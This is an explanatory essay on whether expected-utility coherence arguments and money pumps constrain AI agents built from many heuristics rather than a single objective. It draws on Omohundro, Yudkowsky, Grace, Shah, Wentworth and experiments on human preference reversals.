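# Whether coherence constraints bind on AI agents built from many heuristics instead of one objective

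## Coherence, money pumps and agents made of patches

According to coherence arguments, an agent whose preferences are inconsistent in certain ways can make a series of choices, each acceptable to it, that leaves it with less of something it values and nothing in return. Since about 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have used such arguments to predict that capable AI systems will come to behave as though each were maximising a single quantity. But a learned system may not have a single quantity to maximise, and may instead run on many separate rules of thumb of the form "in situations like this, do that". Researchers disagree about whether coherence arguments apply to such an agent and, if they do, what would push it towards consistency.

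Preferences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and beliefs are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of probability, for instance that the chances of heads and tails add up to 1. Most of the dispute about AI concerns preferences.

### The four axioms

Expected utility theory is about choices among gambles. Let Ω be a finite set of outcomes. A lottery L gives each outcome ω in Ω a probability L(ω), and an outcome that is certain counts as a lottery too. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes L at least as much as M. If L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not, the agent strictly prefers L (in symbols, L ≻ M); if both hold, it is indifferent. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents whose preferences meet four conditions:

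- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: its rankings carry over. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: mixing both sides of a comparison with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the preference. If L ≻ M, then pL + (1−p)N ≻ pM + (1−p)N for every lottery N and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: no lottery is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1−p)N ≻ M and M ≻ qL + (1−q)N.

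Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the conclusion in modern notation. For any agent that meets all four conditions there is a function u, which assigns a real number to each outcome, such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where both sums run over all the outcomes. The function is unique up to a change of scale, from u to au + b with a > 0, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. The implication also runs backwards, so an agent that breaks any of the four conditions has no such function. An agent that does have one is "representable as a maximiser".

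One can construct u by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Completeness ensures that the agent can compare the two options, continuity ensures that a suitable p exists, and transitivity keeps the resulting utilities in a single order. Independence then allows one to replace every outcome in a larger lottery with its equivalent gamble between best and worst. Each lottery thus reduces to one overall probability of getting the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility.

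People often violate independence. In the Allais paradox, many prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two comparisons differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first comparison and nothing in the second.

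### Dominated strategies, money pumps and Dutch books

The theorem does not involve losses, trading partners or the agent's inner workings. Getting from the axioms to a loss takes further argument, and the basic notion in that argument is the dominated strategy, a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2017 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a simple example. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades all eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange. As long as she likes apples, she would have been better off not trading, whatever an orange is worth to her.

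A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off overall, even though the agent finds each trade acceptable at the time. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor in 1955 whose preferences among three contracts form a cycle. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean knows this and charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process.

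Gustafsson holds that such a story is evidence against the professor's preferences only if the professor knew all the coming offers in advance, since losing to someone better informed isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. But a professor who knew the offers and reasoned backwards from the last swap would take the assistant post and stop there. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump, and constructs other series of offers that work against forward-looking agents too.

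The counterpart for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. It values a ticket that pays 0.8 apples on heads at 0.48 apples, and a ticket that pays 0.8 apples on tails at 0.56. The pair is worth 1.04 apples to the agent, so it will trade a whole apple for both tickets. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent gets back only 0.8 apples however the coin lands. Dutch books apply only to beliefs, so someone with coherent probabilities can still have circular preferences among three contracts.

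### An agent made of patches

A patch pairs a trigger, which is a kind of situation, with a response, which is the choice to make in it. A patchwork agent has a list of patches (t₁, r₁), …, (tₙ, rₙ) and a rule for which patch to follow when several triggers are present at once. The patches serve no single objective. The rule may be a fixed order of priority, or it may depend on how active each patch is, as in the "shard theory" of learned values. On that theory, as DragonGod summarises it in *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, a learning system acquires heuristics from past reinforcement, and each heuristic becomes more active in contexts like those in which the system acquired it.

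An incoherent agent cannot have a consistent set of values, since those would make it coherent. In a footnote to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggests that it might instead have "decision criteria" such as "given A and B, choose A" and "given B and C, choose B". These criteria don't determine a choice between A and C, and a patchwork agent is in the same situation.

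Suppose an agent has to choose between three machines.

| Machine | Running cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 3 |
| Y | 115 | 4 |
| Z | 130 | 5 |

The agent has two patches. Under Patch 1, it takes the cheaper machine if the running costs differ by more than 20. Otherwise, Patch 2 applies and it takes the better one. The running costs of X and Y differ by 15, so the agent takes Y over X. Those of Y and Z also differ by 15, so it takes Z over Y. Those of X and Z differ by 30, so Patch 1 applies and it takes X over Z. No utility function u can represent these choices, because u(Y) would have to exceed u(X), u(Z) exceed u(Y), and u(X) exceed u(Z).

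Now suppose each swap costs $1 and no patch responds to a fee that small. An agent that starts with X pays $1 for Y, $1 for Z and $1 to get X back, so each cycle costs it $3. The agent would make the same swaps even if it added the fee to the new machine's running cost, because Y at 116 is within 20 of X at 100, Z at 131 is within 20 of Y at 115, and X at 101 is more than 20 cheaper than Z at 130.

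Each consideration in the example gives a consistent ranking on its own. An agent that always took the cheaper machine would rank them X, Y, Z, and one that always took the better machine would rank them Z, Y, X. The circle arises because the agent switches from cost to quality at a threshold. It appears only when the agent's choices involve all three machines, so an agent that never meets Z can rank X and Y consistently. If all three are offered at once, the two patches don't determine a choice, since every machine loses to one of the others.

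The psychologist Amos Tversky made this sort of rule well known in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). In his example, an employer choosing between two applicants picks the one with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Tversky called the structure a lexicographic semiorder, and noted that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had discussed essentially the same example in 1955. IQ scores are unreliable, so an employer has good reason to ignore small differences in them, and the circular preferences are a side effect of doing so.

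Tversky also looked for the pattern in real choices. He built five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and showed the odds as a sector of a disc so that nobody could calculate with them. From 18 Harvard undergraduates, he picked the eight whose first choices suggested a threshold rule and had each of them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight made intransitive choices. One student took the bigger prize in 75 to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, yet preferred the $5.00 gamble to the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. It is less clear how far this result extends beyond selected students and carefully spaced gambles. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity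 was lacking.

### Objective, representation and exploitability

Debates about coherence often conflate three properties: containing an objective, being representable as a maximiser, and being hard to exploit. An agent contains an objective if some part of it computes how good outcomes are and the rest uses the result to choose, so this property depends on the agent's internal machinery. Whether the agent can be represented as a maximiser depends on its preferences, and how hard it is to exploit depends on both the agent and its surroundings.

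An agent can act as if it were maximizing an objective without containing one. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. Suppose he funds every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. His spending then fits any price per life between $500,000 and $600,000. Robert may have no price in mind. He may even find the idea of pricing a life repugnant, and just move money around until he cannot see how to save anybody else. Conversely, a program may compute a score for every outcome and still choose inconsistently because its estimates are noisy or its search stops early.

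Representability by itself can be a very weak condition. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued, in reasoning that Grace sets out, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever it in fact does in each complete history of the world and 0 to everything else. The same method works for the machine-buyer if "Y when the alternative was X" counts as a different outcome from "Y when the alternative was Z". So representability constrains behaviour only once somebody has specified what the outcomes are. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as distinct only where it is rational to care about the difference. In the machine example, the outcomes are which machine the agent holds and how much money it has left.

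Grace replies to Shah that looking coherent from outside is not enough. She imagines a couple in each of two parked cars. One couple are happy to sit there, and the other couple are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim. The cars behave identically for now, but only one is likely to drive off later. Her software example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. Some odd preference would justify that sequence. But if the assistant just weighs gym access and money unevenly from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money and has a reason to change. Her reply assumes that something inside the assistant counts as a preference. She concedes that it is not obvious what that would be, which is the main difficulty for an agent made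 entirely of patches.

Exploitability is separate from both of the other properties. A perfect maximiser can lose heavily to a trader with better information. The machine-buyer would be safe from the $3 lap if it had one more patch at the top of its list, "refuse any swap that carries a fee", although its free choices would still go in a circle. Gustafsson would object that an agent which truly prefers Y to X must be willing to pay some amount, however small, to get it. That is a reasonable claim about preferences, but it may not be true of patches.

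### Where the dispute came from

The prediction about AI goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whose *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture derived from von Neumann's work in microeconomics. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless its builders counteracted them. One was a drive to clarify goals and represent them as a utility function. The transcript of his conference talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), illustrates the reasoning with a chess program that should also play checkers. Before each action, the program has to decide which game to favor, and it can weigh them using a function that assigns a number to every outcome. But a patch such as "chess before noon, checkers after" would also settle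 the choice.

Yudkowsky's essay is the most widely read version of the idea. Borrowing a line from Omohundro, he wrote that somebody who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. He concluded only that an agent that avoids such waste can be viewed as having consistent values, whatever is going on in its head. He granted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argued that if a powerful machine intelligence made no mistakes that humans could detect, humans might as well think of it as coherent.

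Some critics deny that the theorems establish the claim at all, while others say that the picture does not fit real agents. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has objected that real agents get by on shortcuts and patches, and DragonGod makes a similar case at greater length in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*. "Strong coherence" means decision making that approximates the maximisation of a single fixed utility function. DragonGod sees none in humans or other animals and thinks it is unlikely to emerge from deep learning. This is a fair description of humans and animals, but Omohundro's prediction was about systems that rewrite themselves. Today's patchy agents are evidence against it only if they have been under pressure to become something else.

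### How an argument could change an agent

A coherence argument doesn't change a machine's behavior unless something responds to the losses that incoherence causes. Grace lists three main ways this could happen: the agent reforms itself, the process that produces the agent reforms it, or the agent loses out to more coherent competitors.

Omohundro expected agents to become coherent by reforming themselves. A companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists roughly what this requires. The agent must detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to deserve its attention, the prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. The machine-buyer fails the first condition, since neither of its patches looks at more than one pair of machines. Even a reflective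 agent might miss the problem. When Tversky explained transitivity to his students after the experiment, they were almost certain that their own choices had satisfied it. An agent could also notice the lost $3 and conclude that losing it must be fine, because the loss amounts to three swaps that were each worth making.

An outside process can reform an agent that has none of this self-knowledge. A designer may read the accounts and rewrite Patch 1, or a selection procedure may keep whichever version of the agent scores best. In these cases, the preferences that matter are the makers'. Grace points out that coherence arguments may not apply at all to an agent with behavioural tendencies but no preferences of its own, yet a mismatch between its behaviour and what its makers want would produce a similar force. Competition would likewise favour agents that handle money and other resources consistently,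 whatever their internal structure. Levine relies on this mechanism when he suggests that competition may come to select for agents that are well modelled as maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way.

Grace worked out only the case of self-reform in detail. She expected the other two to be similar but said she had not thought them through. She also did not claim to know how strong any of these forces are. Humans still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, and she took this as a sign that the pressure on them has been modest. She did not think the inference carries over easily to machines, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took humans all that time, and because the strength of the pressure depends on how hard it is for a given agent to change.

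## What counts as a loss for an agent with no single objective

A money pump leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. An agent with a utility function has lost if its final holdings have less utility than its initial ones. The machine-buyer has only two patches, and they led it to make every swap in its $3 lap. Calling the lap a loss requires a standard, and Rohin Shah's argument suggests that the agent's behaviour alone cannot supply one.

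### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The function that fits the twitching creature can be adapted to fit any agent. Let h be the whole history of the world so far and a be an action. Then U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. For the machine-buyer, U assigns 1 to each of the three swaps, so the lap gets the maximum score even though it loses $3.

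In Grace's account, Shah infers from this that if every observable sequence of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, then learning that a system is a maximiser rules out no behaviour. It doesn't show that the system pursues goals in the ordinary sense, which involves acting similarly across situations and building up resources. And since plenty of behaviour is harmless, a property that all behaviour shares cannot by itself imply that AI is dangerous. Grace gives the example of somebody who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The axioms allow people to care about whole trips instead of single stops, so the traveller may simply have wanted to spend some time in Paris, even though the airline could claim to have money-pumped them.

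Shah argues that the coherence theorems don't establish that an intelligent system will have goals. He thinks people probably will build systems with goals, but he bases that on facts about people and how they build AI.

### Grace's reply

Grace accepts Shah's function but rejects the inference from it. The function shows only that coherence alone doesn't rule out any behaviour. An argument can still matter by making some kinds of behaviour more likely.

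A defender of Shah could restate his point in terms of probability, arguing that if every agent is already coherent under some description, no agent is under pressure to change, so no behaviour becomes more likely. Grace answers with her example of the parked cars, which she uses to argue that coherence constrains behaviour together with the preferences and beliefs that produce it, so two agents that behave alike can be under different pressure.

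Grace's gym assistant ends up with an evening-only membership at $6 a week. The $5 membership it started with lacked morning classes, but an evening-only member can't attend those anyway. So the owner pays a dollar a week more for fewer hours. If the assistant wants its owner to have more money, as Grace supposes, that preference gives it a reason to change the policy.

The change is also likely to go in a particular direction. Grace imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls. If it becomes consistent, it will more probably settle on a price of about 12 than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. Few starting points lead to an agent that only wants to perform one exact sequence of twitches. Consistent agents also waste less effort working against themselves, so she guesses that becoming consistent tends to make agents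 more goal-directed. She presents these as plausible hypotheses and does not claim to have tested them.

All of this depends on the assistant wanting money. Suppose it instead has three patches: buy any gym membership under $10, accept any upgrade that costs $2 or less, and accept any discount. It would make the same purchases, but it would have no general preference for money to give it a reason to stop. Grace concedes that coherence arguments may not apply to this kind of agent. She is also unsure whether a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent.

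Grace suggests a rough test: part of an agent might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has objected that this test is also about behaviour, so Shah's construction still applies. His objection is strong when choices are the only evidence, but weaker when somebody can inspect the mechanism. Patch 1 compares running costs, so describing the machine-buyer as an agent that loves swapping would be a mistake, even though the description fits all its choices.

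### Three standards of loss

If the agent's preferences are too thin to define a loss, we can judge losses by the choices its separate patches produce, by what its owner wants, or by resources that are useful for almost anything, such as money. The table applies these standards to the machine-buyer, comparing its position after each swap with its position before the lap. The comparison counts one period's running costs as well as the $1 fees. For the patches, the table shows which of the two positions the agent would choose if offered both side by side.

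| Standard | Has Y, paid $1 | Has Z, paid $2 | Has X, paid $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own patches | better | worse | no verdict |
| An owner who values a point of quality at $20 | +$4 | +$8 | −$3 |
| An owner who values a point of quality at $10 | −$6 | −$12 | −$3 |
| Money alone | −$16 | −$32 | −$3 |

The agent's patches don't count one completed lap as a loss. The positions before and after it differ by $3, which is too little for Patch 1 to apply, and Patch 2 doesn't rank them either because the machines are equally good. A loss appears only after seven laps, when the agent has paid $21 and, under Patch 1, would choose its original position over its present one. But nobody offers it that choice, since each offer concerns only the next swap. So the patches can support self-correction only in an agent that keeps a running total and compares distant points in its own history. Even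 then, the agent can't use the patches to decide which of them to change.

Each owner's standard determines what counts as a loss at every stage. Both owners lose $3 on the full lap, but they disagree about where the agent should have stopped. The owner who values a point at $20 thinks it should have kept Z, while the owner who values a point at $10 thinks it should never have given up X. Both have a reason to retrain or rewrite the agent, but they would make different changes.

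An owner's aims can also conflict with those of a perfectly coherent agent. Grace mentions an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose AI pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday. The AI may consistently value red balls more on Tuesdays, but it and the owner could still have done better together, which gives the owner a reason to change the AI. Conversely, an owner who wanted to try all three machines might be happy to pay for the lap. Owners therefore have reason to push an agent towards consistency only where its inconsistency gets in the way of what they want.

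Loss can be measured in money even if the agent has no owner and no preferences, but the measure is crude. Used alone, it counts every upgrade as a loss, because the better machines cost more to run. The result is uncontroversial only when the agent completes a cycle and has its old machine back, since the fees are then the only remaining difference. This is why money pumps are built as cycles. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* also counts time and lost opportunities, and by that measure an agent that goes round in circles for free still loses something.

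A resource-based standard fits competition best, since an agent that runs out of money has to stop even if it doesn't mind the loss. *Agency and Coherence* makes a similar argument about replicators, things that copy themselves. Those with coherent reflexes never double back, so they are better at reaching a given situation, and selection favours them when that situation improves their fitness. This mechanism doesn't penalise doubling back if it uses up nothing that affects survival or copying.

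Whether an agent loses resources also depends on who is trying to take them. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says a system acts like an agent if nobody can pump resources out of it, and the other would add the qualifier "with respect to you". A patchwork agent may be safe from one trader but lose steadily to another who knows which situations trigger its patches.

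### When two options count as the same

Calling the lap a circle assumes that getting X back is the same outcome as having kept it. Suppose that outcomes also include the machine the agent owned just before. The machine-buyer's choices are then:

- Y after owning X, over X after owning X
- Z after owning Y, over Y after owning Y
- X after owning Z, over Z after owning Z

These are six different options, and each appears in only one comparison, so there is no cycle. All three choices fit a function that assigns 1 to a newly acquired machine and 0 to one the agent already had. On this description, the agent likes novelty and pays $1 for it each time.

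Sometimes a finer description of an outcome is correct. The philosopher John Broome imagines a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go to the mountains. For Maurice, that differs from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Broome's rule, like Gustafsson's, is that outcomes differ only where it is rational to care about the difference. Cowardice plausibly meets that condition, but having previously owned Y does not seem to. Applying the rule requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, and the axioms don't provide that judgement.

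Ngo has argued that this problem is hard to avoid in real environments. If outcomes are whole histories, Shah's construction applies. If they are momentary states of the world, some sensible goals no longer count as preferences. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, but a single state of the world may not contain enough information to tell whether that has happened. An agent also never returns to exactly the same state, because it is older and may remember what it did. So a person who refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later has, strictly speaking, faced two different choices.

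In practice, people ignore such differences. Ngo thinks that once a theory depends on which differences people find important, the mathematics no longer supports a prediction about advanced AI. A commenter on his essay suggested treating two histories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process is likely to respond to the difference. One random series of twitches would then be equivalent to another, and nobody could use Shah's function to justify the twitching. This works fairly well where a trainer or a market does the optimising, because its criteria determine which differences matter, but it is less helpful for a patchwork agent left to correct itself.

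### Valuing only the final state

Another way to give coherence content is to decide beforehand that only later states of the world have value. In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a result that does this. At each time t, the world is in a state S and the agent picks an action. The state and action together determine the next state, without chance. The agent's policy may depend on the time and the current state. Only the state at a final time T has value.

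According to the theorem, some policies are not optimal for any values of the final states except the trivial ones, which make every final state equally good. These are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together. The proof works backwards from the end. Let V[S, T] be the value of S as a final state, and for earlier times let

V[S, t] = the largest V[S′, t+1] among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step.

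An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value V. Suppose the agent can reach both A and B at time t from either of two earlier states. If it picks A from one and B from the other, it can be optimal only if V[A, t] = V[B, t]. The final states it reaches from A and from B must then be equally valuable. If such equalities connect all the final states, they all have the same value.

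Suppose that swaps are free, that any of the three machines is available at every step, and that the agent always keeps the machine it has. It keeps X when it could have Y, so X must be at least as valuable as Y. But it also keeps Y when it could have X, so the two must be equally valuable, and so must Z. This agent cannot be trying to end up with any particular machine, even though nobody has taken anything from it. Wentworth and Lorell stress that the argument does not involve trades, adversaries or money pumps.

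The machine-buyer's cycle has the same effect. If its last step before T is a choice between keeping its machine and making its usual swap, then Y must be at least as valuable as X, Z as Y, and X as Z, so all three are equal. But if the agent could also end up with no machine, and always takes one when it can, its choices are optimal for a function that assigns 1 to having any machine and 0 to having none. A local cycle therefore forces some outcomes to have equal value but still lets others differ, so a patchwork agent with a few circular patches among many consistent ones still counts as maximising something.

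Whether circling counts as a loss also depends on what the state records. If it records only the machine, an agent could circle for months and still be optimal, so long as it always finished with Z. If it also records the agent's money, the final state reflects the fees for circling, and under any values that rise with money, the agent would have done better to go straight to Z.

Coherence constrains the agent only if there are no earlier rewards. If any step could carry any reward, a reward function could reward whatever the agent does, as Shah's does, and every policy would be optimal for some reward function. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Charges in suitable places can produce any field, but where there are no charges, fields have to obey strict equations. Similarly, coherence constrains decisions aimed at something far away in time.

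They expect the result to extend to agents that are only approximately optimal, since an inconsistent choice between A and B would then mean that the two options differ in value by at most a small amount. Uncertainty is a bigger problem, because the proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. The theorem also assumes that the agent has no memory apart from the state. More basically, a patchwork agent may not care about the final state. The machine-buyer's patches respond to the current offer. The theorem implies that the buyer isn't steering towards a particular machine, but this is a loss only if the buyer, or somebody else, cares which machine it ends up with.

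### Stored values that have to agree

Many systems plan for distant outcomes by storing, or caching, estimates of how useful intermediate steps are. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), Wentworth starts with a simpler cache, a list of Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, we can tell from those three alone that at least one is wrong.

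He then describes a game in which a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and changes it over ten turns. On each turn, the player can double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The score depends only on the final number. An efficient player stores the best score still achievable from each number at each turn. From 23, which is not divisible by 5, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The score stored for 23 at turn 5 must therefore equal the highest score stored for those four numbers at turn 6.

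This requirement holds whatever the final numbers are worth, so we can check the player's estimates for mistakes without knowing its goal. A wrong entry affects behaviour only if it changes which move looks best, so Wentworth's conclusion that an agent whose stored values fail such checks doesn't maximise any utility function over final outcomes is slightly too strong. But a serious mismatch can make the player choose the wrong move. Wentworth thinks something similar happens when people pick up the idea that spreading some message is very important, without connecting it to anything they ultimately want.

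The argument applies to a patchwork agent if its patches store conclusions about what serves a further goal. A conflict between them then suggests that at least one is mistaken or out of date. But the machine-buyer's patches store choices, not values, and it has no further goal for them to serve. Later in the essay, Wentworth drops the assumption of stored values and asks whether any coherent set of values would fit a given policy. His example is a system that gives up a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. No values fit if the system has to choose at random between equally good options. If it can break ties in any way, values fit only if all three foods have the same value, as X, Y and Z must.

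Commenters on the essay raised two difficulties. The first is that agents can mix long-range goals with other concerns, like a man who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour the whole way. The second is that, on a common way of modelling language models, every one of them counts as coherent. Each state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Two different texts never lead to the same state, so a language model never faces the same options from two different positions. To find an inconsistency, somebody first has to decide that two different texts present the same choice.

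## Exploitation by others: when inconsistency costs money

The machine-buyer doesn't seek out swaps, so its circular choices cost it $3 per cycle only if a dealer makes the right offers. The size of the loss therefore depends on the dealer as well as on the patches.

### What an exploiter has to do

The dealer first has to find the inconsistency, which no single choice reveals. With 100 machines there are 4,950 pairs to check, but the dealer needs to find only one circle of preferences. A dealer who has guessed that the agent ignores cost differences of up to 20 can skip most of that search and start with machines whose running costs are 15 apart.

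The offers also have to come in the right order. Whichever machine the agent has, it accepts only the next one in the circle. If it starts with X, a dealer who offers Y, then Z, then X sells three swaps, while a dealer who offers Z, then Y, then X sells only one.

If the agent adds the dealer's fee to the running cost of the new machine, it will pay up to $5 to move from X to Y or from Y to Z. At $6, the running costs differ by 21 with the fee included, so Patch 1 takes over and the agent keeps the machine that is cheaper to run. It will pay anything under $10 to get from Z back to X. A careful dealer can therefore charge $5, $5 and $9 and make $19 per cycle, but a dealer who asks for $6 each time sells nothing to an agent that starts with X. Patch 1 thus protects the agent from dealers who charge too much, although it has nothing to do with fraud.

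Finally, the dealer has to repeat the cycle of trades before anyone changes the agent. The owner may notice the losses in the accounts and have the agent fixed, or the developer may release a new version for an unrelated reason.

### A rough estimate of the loss

These conditions suggest a simple estimate:

expected loss = N × m × p × f × T

Here N is the number of copies of the agent, m is the number of offers each copy gets per period, p is the chance that an offer completes a losing step, f is the fee, and T is the number of periods before somebody repairs the agent. A swap counts as a losing step if it is part of a full lap. Over a long run, the unfinished lap at the end hardly matters.

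Suppose one copy of the machine-buyer gets one offer a day for 30 days, at $1 a swap. If the dealer doesn't know the pattern and offers one of the other two machines at random, p is ½ and the expected loss is 1 × 1 × ½ × $1 × 30 = $15. A dealer who knows the right order can expect $30, which is still too little to pay for much study of the agent.

With 100,000 identical copies, the same calculation gives $1.5 million for the ignorant dealer and $3 million for the informed one. A pattern the dealer finds in one copy works on all the others, so the takings grow with the number of copies while the cost of finding the pattern stays the same. People are usually harder to exploit on this scale because their inconsistencies differ.

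The factors aren't independent, though. Raising the fee above $5 cuts p to zero for most swaps, and more copies may mean a faster repair. Exploitation is most likely to get an agent repaired when one owner bears all the losses. Suppose one owner runs all 100,000 copies and investigates once the total loss reaches $10,000. At 50 cents a day, a single copy would take about 55 years to lose that much, but 100,000 copies would take under five hours, so the owner would lose about $10,000 instead of $1.5 million. If each copy belonged to a different owner, each owner would lose 50 cents a day, and perhaps none of them would investigate.

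### People who meet a money pump

People often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and an arbitrageur can exploit it. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein explains to a college student how this would work. Bet A gave him an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost him 150. Bet B gave him a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost him 100. The bets were worth almost the same on average, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student had chosen B three times out of three, but his latest bids were 550 points for A and 400 for B.

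He saw the mismatch and said he had "no qualms" about it. Lichtenstein then talked him through a money pump. He would pay her 550 points for A, swap A for B, and sell B back to her for 401, which would leave him 149 points down with no bet. Before the first round was over, he remarked that he was losing money. But he found it hard to say what he would change. To be consistent while still choosing B, he would have to price A below 400, and he thought it was worth more than that. He also didn't think he would be happier playing A, and the interview ended with the problem unsolved.

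In several experiments, people who went through arbitrage trades soon stopped reversing their preferences. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) reports results from *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990). Reversals fell from 39 to 5 among participants who went through at most two arbitrage transactions, and from 55 to 1 after three transactions in a group with no limit. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found a slower decline, from 33% at first to about half that after three rounds and below 5% after the ninth. In a 1985 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, arbitrage didn't make reversals less common, but it cut their average cost by 39%.

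This is fairly good evidence that repeated, visible losses change what people do, but it is less clear whether they make people's preferences consistent. A participant who stops reversing may have worked out what both bets are worth, or may just have learned another special-case rule, never to price a long shot above a safe bet. Arkes and colleagues mention an experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) in which market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite reversal more common, with people choosing the long shot but putting the higher price on the safe bet. The experimenters blamed a feature of their procedure, but the result shows that one inconsistency can disappear without preferences becoming consistent.

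Arkes and colleagues, by contrast, found little evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. Of 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive choice, none showed a person being continually exploited through a cycle of three or more options. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related effects, only four tested whether reversals left people worse off. Another 200 publications covered people and animals whose choice between two options changes when a third becomes available, and none showed that this harmed them. The researchers also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 specialists for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They got ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look.

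As they acknowledge, this is an absence of evidence. Many researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, and those who looked for them and found none may have had trouble publishing. However, there is a little evidence against such costs. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems, and those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who did not.

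The arbitrage experiments and the literature review are compatible. Long-running money pumps should be rare even if inconsistent preferences are common, because a person who sees the loss in the first round is a poor target. The student was protected because he could see his points disappearing, but the machine-buyer lacks this protection because it keeps no running total.

### Inconsistency at the supermarket

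Laboratory pumps measure what happens when somebody actively exploits people. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) examines how much an exploiter could take from ordinary consumers, using the grocery purchases of 494 households in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993.

Their measure works as follows. Suppose a household buys basket x at prices p, and later buys basket x′ at prices p′. If it could have bought x′ for less the first time and x for less the second time, its choices are inconsistent. An arbitrageur could have bought each basket when it was cheap and resold it to the household when it was expensive, for a profit of

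p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Dividing by the household's total spending on the two baskets gives the money pump index. For example, a household might buy 4 packs of coffee and 1 of crackers when coffee costs $3 and crackers $2, then 1 of coffee and 4 of crackers when the prices are the other way round. It pays $14 each time, but each basket would have cost $11 at the other prices. The arbitrageur could make $6 on $28 of spending, an index of about 21%.

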